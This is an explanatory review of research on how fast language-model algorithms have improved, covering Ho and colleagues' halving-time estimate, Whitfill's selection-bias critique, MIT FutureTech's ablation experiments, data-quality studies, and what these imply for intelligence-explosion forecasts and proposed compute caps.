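"Algorithmic progress in language models" acknowledges most of the problems with its estimate. The hardest to fix is that compute and algorithms improved at the same time. If newer models are nearly always bigger, a statistical fit can explain the same drop in loss with slightly more compute and slightly less algorithmic progress, or the reverse. The paper's main defence is that different formulas gave similar answers. The preprint's result was 8.0 months with a correction for vocabulary size and 8.8 months with E put back in. This makes it unlikely that one odd formula produced the result, but every version used the same data and would share any bias in it.

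The data were also sparse, especially before 2017, and many papers omitted basic facts such as the parameter count. As a cruder check, the authors compared the compute used by a well-known older model with that of later models that matched its score. This gave halving times of 6 to 15 months in the preprint and about 11 to 17 months in the NeurIPS version. The NeurIPS figures suggest slower progress than the headline estimate but are still within its widened interval.

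Researchers had not all tested their models the same way. The authors replied that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, more than they thought changes in testing could plausibly explain. For the NeurIPS version, they also checked what each model had trained on. About 85% had trained on the benchmark's training portion but not its test portion, and most of the rest had trained on both. Using only the 85% gave an estimate of 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 months from the full set.

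One check found no statistically significant progress at all. The main analysis counts the size of the training dataset, but developers sometimes train on the same text many times. The check instead counted every pass over the data, assuming a single pass where the number wasn't reported. The paper treats this result with suspicion because a model learns less from each repetition, and some papers reported 100 to 1,000 passes. An alternative that allowed for these diminishing returns gave an estimate of 5.8 months.

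Finally, the estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out what developers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning and prompting a model to reason step by step. This limit, which the paper states clearly, has become more important since 2024 because much of the recent progress has come from training models to reason.

Ho and colleagues kept their main estimate of about eight months in the NeurIPS paper but gave a much wider interval. The preprint's abstract had a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, while the conference abstract had a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The wider interval corresponds to a yearly gain of between about 1.5× and 64×.

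| Halving time, with 95% interval | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4–14.8) |
| Aggregate of several formulas | 7.8 months (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9–24.6) |

The two abstracts quote different rows of this table. The preprint's interval is for the preferred formula and the conference paper's is for the aggregate, so much of the apparent widening comes from switching between them. The rest arose because the authors corrected errors in their data, which shortened the preferred estimate by more than two months, and rebuilt the aggregate to cover a wider variety of formulas. The aggregate better reflects the uncertainty, because nobody can be sure which formula is right.

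### Whitfill's objection

The most serious criticism came from outside the team, in Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). In the formula, the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, so every lab has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill pointed out that this is hard to believe, and that it can bias the result because labs can see how good their methods are, for example from small experiments, before they decide how much data and compute to use.

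If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons. The fit includes the amount of data but not the differences between labs' algorithms, so it attributes too much to scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. The bias can also go the other way. A lab with much better algorithms might release the leading model without a huge dataset, while its rivals use far more data to keep up. Scale then looks less useful than it is, and the fit overestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill didn't claim to know which was more common.

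To see how large the bias could be, he ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates and an assumed true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and hidden algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautioned that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed labs differ.

Whitfill also had some evidence that the bias makes the estimate too high. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, where this bias can't arise, the exponent β on training data is about 0.37. One of his two sources for that figure was a replication by Besiroglu, Erdil and others. The joint paper's fit has a β of about 0.04. The method divides by β, so if 0.37 is right, the estimated rate of progress could be about nine times too high. In the worked example above, effective data would take about seven years to double instead of nine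 months.

The factor of nine is much weaker evidence than the general argument. Whitfill called it a first pass and said the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had noticed the mismatch and suggested that most of their models were in a range of compute where the data can't distinguish a steep scaling law from a shallow one. A rate nine times slower would also mean that algorithms improve by only about 12% a year, which is hard to reconcile with how much better recent models are than older models trained with similar compute.

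As a remedy, Whitfill proposed running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding cases where something unrelated to a lab's algorithms changed its compute. He also found a bug in the joint paper's code, but it had little effect on the numbers.

### Ho's revised view

Ho accepted the criticism. In a 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter, which presents its authors' views rather than Epoch's, he called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper. But he still thought the compute needed for a given capability was falling several-fold each year. His best guess was about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. This is equivalent to the compute needed halving every 3.6 months, with a range of about two months to a year.

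Ho's new guess includes post-training, so it doesn't directly replace the 2024 figure, which he now rounded to 3× a year. He also relied on newer studies that mostly measure pre-training but include some gains from later stages. Their central estimates ran from 3× to about 20× a year, and the lowest came from a paper that Whitfill co-wrote. Ho found the agreement on rapid progress reassuring, but these studies also compare existing models after the fact, so Whitfill's objection applies to them too.

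A comparison that doesn't need a fitted formula gives some independent support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculated that this implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one benchmark, and developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks. Still, the improvement is hard to explain if algorithms and data have barely improved.

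Ho was less sure what the progress consists of. At 10× a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs don't look that different. He suspected that much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by larger models. When a small model learns from a larger one's output, researchers usually count only the small model's compute, which makes the software look more efficient than it is. His other explanation was that a few innovations become more valuable as models grow.

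## FutureTech's test of the joint estimate and its effect on forecasts

Most of the evidence that some innovations become more valuable as models grow comes from MIT. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to try to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. Six of the seven authors were at FutureTech, and Thompson, who also co-wrote the joint paper, supervised the project. Nobody from Epoch took part. The team presented the paper in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

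FutureTech trained its own models with and without particular innovations and compared them, whereas the joint paper relied on the published results of old models. Training its own models largely avoids Whitfill's objection, because FutureTech decides how much compute each method gets.

### Experiments on small models

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. FutureTech took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced its newer parts with older ones one at a time, and measured how many times as much compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss. That factor is the newer part's compute-equivalent gain.

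Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave 1.17×. Better schedules for the size of the training steps gave less than 1.05×, and a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44×. The largest gain within the transformer, 1.87×, came from moving the operation that stabilizes the network's internal values.

The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the separate gains. When the team put back four older parts at once to imitate the original 2017 transformer, the product was 3.55× but the measured gain was 1.33×. When they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main type of recurrent network before transformers, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues suggested that this is because a system's parts are suited to each other.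 A Model T engine might do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so this kind of swap exaggerates how much engines have improved.

For innovations that are hard to test on tiny models, the team used estimates from other papers: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3× for better data, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×, roughly 1/290 of 22,000×.

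### Transformers against LSTMs

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each type. C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute:

modern transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To match the transformer's loss, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. These formulas give an advantage of about 6× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 90× at 10¹⁸.

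The transformer is thus a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Later refinements to it are mostly not scale-dependent. The imitation 2017 transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093.

In the joint paper, by contrast, the transformer's gain rose only slightly with scale, from 6.6× at 10²² FLOP to 7.2× at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues had also tried formulas in which the scaling exponents changed over time. These predicted the old models' scores almost as well as the main formula did, so the historical data weren't enough to determine whether the gains depended on scale.

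FutureTech identified one other scale-dependent innovation, the switch to the Chinchilla scaling law. In 2020, Kaplan and others gave the influential advice to use most additional compute for more parameters. The Chinchilla researchers showed in 2022 that training data should grow about as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula, without new training runs, to calculate how much extra compute the older advice requires, and found that this extra grows steadily at large scales.

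They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 compute budget:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the logarithmic gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer, following the 2020 advice | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All scale-independent innovations | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. By this measure, scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the progress.

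The total in the table comes from the latest version of the paper and is much less certain than it looks. In the ICML abstract, Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930×, about twice as much, with a similar share for scale-dependent changes. When the team made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents a quarter larger or smaller, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data. Hardly anyone has studied how to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

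### The comparison with 22,000×

FutureTech used the wrong period when it compared its total with the joint paper's 22,000-fold gain. Its paper dates that gain to 2012–2023, but the joint paper dates it to 2014–2023. Halving every eight months for eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000× (2^16.5).

The starting year has little effect on FutureTech's own total, because the two innovations that dominate it date from 2017 and 2022, but it greatly affects how well the results agree. FutureTech's 3,360× is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000× and 28 times smaller than 93,000×, but only 3.5 times smaller than the 11,600× that the eight-month rate gives for nine years. FutureTech put its yearly rate at 2.1×, but spreading the same total over nine years gives about 2.5×, much closer to the joint paper's 2.8×.

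The range of 485× to 35,860× is too wide for any of these comparisons to confirm or refute the joint estimate. The experiments are better evidence about the sources of the progress than about its size.

### Why the baseline matters

If nobody improved on the transformer after 2017 but developers trained a larger one every year, the algorithm would still seem to get better every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. It would show no improvement when compared with an earlier transformer.

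Gundlach and colleagues used a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers to show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. The models' efficiency grew by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stayed at 2× relative to ordinary transformers. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict years of rapid progress relative to LSTMs without predicting any improvement over current models.

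An online commentary, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), used this result to dismiss the eight-month halving as mostly an artefact of Epoch's method. That goes too far, because if the extrapolation is roughly right, frontier developers did save that much compute by not using LSTMs. But the halving time is a poor measure of how often researchers find new ideas, which is how many people had interpreted it.

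### Ho's reply

The argument wasn't new to Epoch. Six months before FutureTech's paper, Epoch's newsletter published a guest post by Josephson (2025), *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, about work by a University of Chicago group. In that work, three innovations that help at any scale together gave a gain of about 3.5× on a 165-million-parameter model. From the literature, Josephson estimated that the transformer gave a gain of 10× to 50× at large scale, and that innovations like it accounted for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

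Ho responded to FutureTech in the Epoch AI newsletter post where he revised his own estimate. He largely accepted that gains depend on scale, and concluded that almost all estimates of software progress, including his own, had been misleading about its causes. He thanked Gundlach and Fogelson for their feedback on the post, so researchers at the two groups were still in contact.

Ho had two main objections. FutureTech had trained LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and drawn conclusions about models at 10²² or 10²³, which he called "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He thought the slopes might change in between. After speaking to Gundlach, he blamed the small scale of the experiments on a shortage of compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, a model Nvidia introduced in 2017.

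Ho also thought the paper gave too little attention to data and post-training. FutureTech took its figure for data from the literature and left out post-training. Ho pointed out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms can.

### How much of the progress is better data

FutureTech's experiments couldn't detect gains from better data because every model trained on the same collection of web text. The joint estimate includes those gains, but its formula can't separate them from gains made by using the same text better.

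Ho took the case for data mainly from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge argued that Qwen3 (2025) has almost the same design as Llama 2 (2023) but performs far better because its developers trained it on text and exercises much closer to the tasks people test. He also pointed to data-labelling companies with revenues of about $1 billion each. He said he was arguing from experience, without detailed evidence, and suggested training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change matters more.

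Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment much like this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public text dataset, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a 12.0× gain, while replacing the recipe gave 3.7×.

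Those gains would multiply to 44×, but Patel and Han found that the two changes together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. As in FutureTech's ablations, adding up separate improvements overstates the total.

The result is compatible with FutureTech's, because the period starts after the switch to transformers. It also comes from small models, which may benefit more from careful filtering. Large models can learn from mediocre text without much harm, and filtering too strictly leaves them with too little text. Patel and Han also thought that the main value of many model improvements was to make very large training runs possible, which a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure. Data is therefore a strong candidate for explaining much of the progress since 2019, but nobody has shown that it matters three times as much as algorithms at the frontier.

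### Who gains from better algorithms

When the joint paper came out in 2024, Thompson told MIT CSAIL that it had "important implications for the democratization of AI", because each year more users could achieve levels of performance that had been out of reach. The later paper, which he also co-wrote, found that developers with the most compute gain most from better algorithms. It estimated that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might be worth only 20×, less than the 32× expected from Moore's law.

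These claims conflict less than they seem to. People who use a model benefit when a large developer makes it cheaper, whether or not they could have trained it themselves. But the 2024 remark was too optimistic for people who want to train their own models.

In MIT FutureTech's *Is there a "secret sauce" in AI development?* (2026), Mertens, Thompson and Fischl-Lanzoni analysed 809 language models from 2022 to 2025. Unlike the earlier joint paper's method, theirs allows some developers to be more efficient than others. They found that scale explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, while proprietary techniques and shared algorithmic progress mattered more for models further behind.

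### What forecasters took from the 2024 figure

Gundlach and colleagues argued that two forecasts wrongly assume smooth efficiency gains regardless of scale. One is AI 2027, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years, and the other is GATE, Epoch's economic model. It is hard to establish a link between either forecast and the joint estimate.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for AI 2027, assumes no growth in training compute. Its median estimate of the time from an AI that outperforms the best human programmers to superintelligence is about a year, with an 80% interval from a few months to more than 70 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland judged how long human researchers would need for each step and how much AI would speed up the work, so they didn't need a halving time for compute.

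The scenario's model of when such a programmer would arrive used a rate of algorithmic progress. In the online discussion *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic objected that the rate after 2028 was 1.5× a year, half the earlier rate. One of the modellers answered that he had put in such numbers as "quick guesses". The earlier rate would have been 3× a year, which matches the joint estimate in round numbers, but the match doesn't show where the modellers got their figure.

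GATE is more closely connected to the joint paper, because Erdil, Besiroglu, Ho and Sevilla worked on both. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, says in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that GATE starts from the training compute that human-level AI would require and models how automated research would bring its arrival forward. Algorithmic progress is therefore central to the model. However, the shared authorship doesn't prove that GATE uses the 2024 number.

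The clearest documented use is in estimates of the returns to AI research, which forecasters use to judge whether AI could rapidly improve itself. Ho, crediting Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, wrote that these estimates relied on the joint paper's estimate of 3× a year.

### The software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research improve their own software ever faster. Models of it usually depend on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If efficiency quadruples, for example, r is 2. The loop accelerates if r is above 1 and dies out if r is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

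To estimate r, researchers compare past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort, so faster progress means a higher r. Replacing 3× a year with Ho's guess of 10× would roughly double r if the figures for research effort stayed the same, because 10× a year is about 2.1 times as many doublings as 3×. Ho thought the increase would be several-fold. An estimate of 0.8 would become about 1.7, which is high enough to predict an explosion. But Ho wasn't sure that progress had been so fast before the recent boom in post-training, and a rate from recent years shouldn't be compared with research effort from earlier years.

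Scale dependence lowers r. The usual calculation attributes all past efficiency gains to researchers, including those that came from training larger transformers. In an explosion driven only by software, training compute stays fixed and those gains stop. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) roughly estimates the size of the effect, using numbers from the first version of FutureTech's paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the growing compute frontier. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, with nearly all of that gain coming from the switch to transformers.

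That would roughly halve r and cancel the increase from Ho's higher rate. It's only an illustration, since Ho's 10× includes post-training and nobody has measured how those gains depend on scale. Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, though still possible. He put the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%.

AI researchers might get around the bottleneck by finding many innovations that work at any scale, or one that scales much better than the transformer. Josephson reported Davidson's objection that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few frontier-scale runs take place. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

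Better data may be the most promising route. AI systems could test ways of filtering text much as people do now, and Ho suggested that they might build better training environments without more training compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that such bottlenecks would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

Forethought also argued that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. If some kinds of algorithm are useful only in larger training runs, an explosion that begins after compute has grown further might produce more discoveries than past progress suggests. This is possible, but the historical evidence consists of two innovations, too few to tell what the next one would look like.

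The AI 2027 forecasters have since added a different kind of dependence on compute. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they changed their model to reflect that developers must train a new system before most software improvements take effect. This requirement delays the feedback loop even if an innovation is equally useful at every scale.

The same question affects proposals to limit AI development. One draft international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. It also says that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. At that rate the cap would soon become ineffective, which is a reason to restrict algorithmic research as well. Forethought argued that if most past gains required more compute, a cap would last longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Another plan, AI 2040, would let training runs grow to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic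 progress. Forethought was more sceptical of this plan because the best algorithms would be much easier to notice at that scale.
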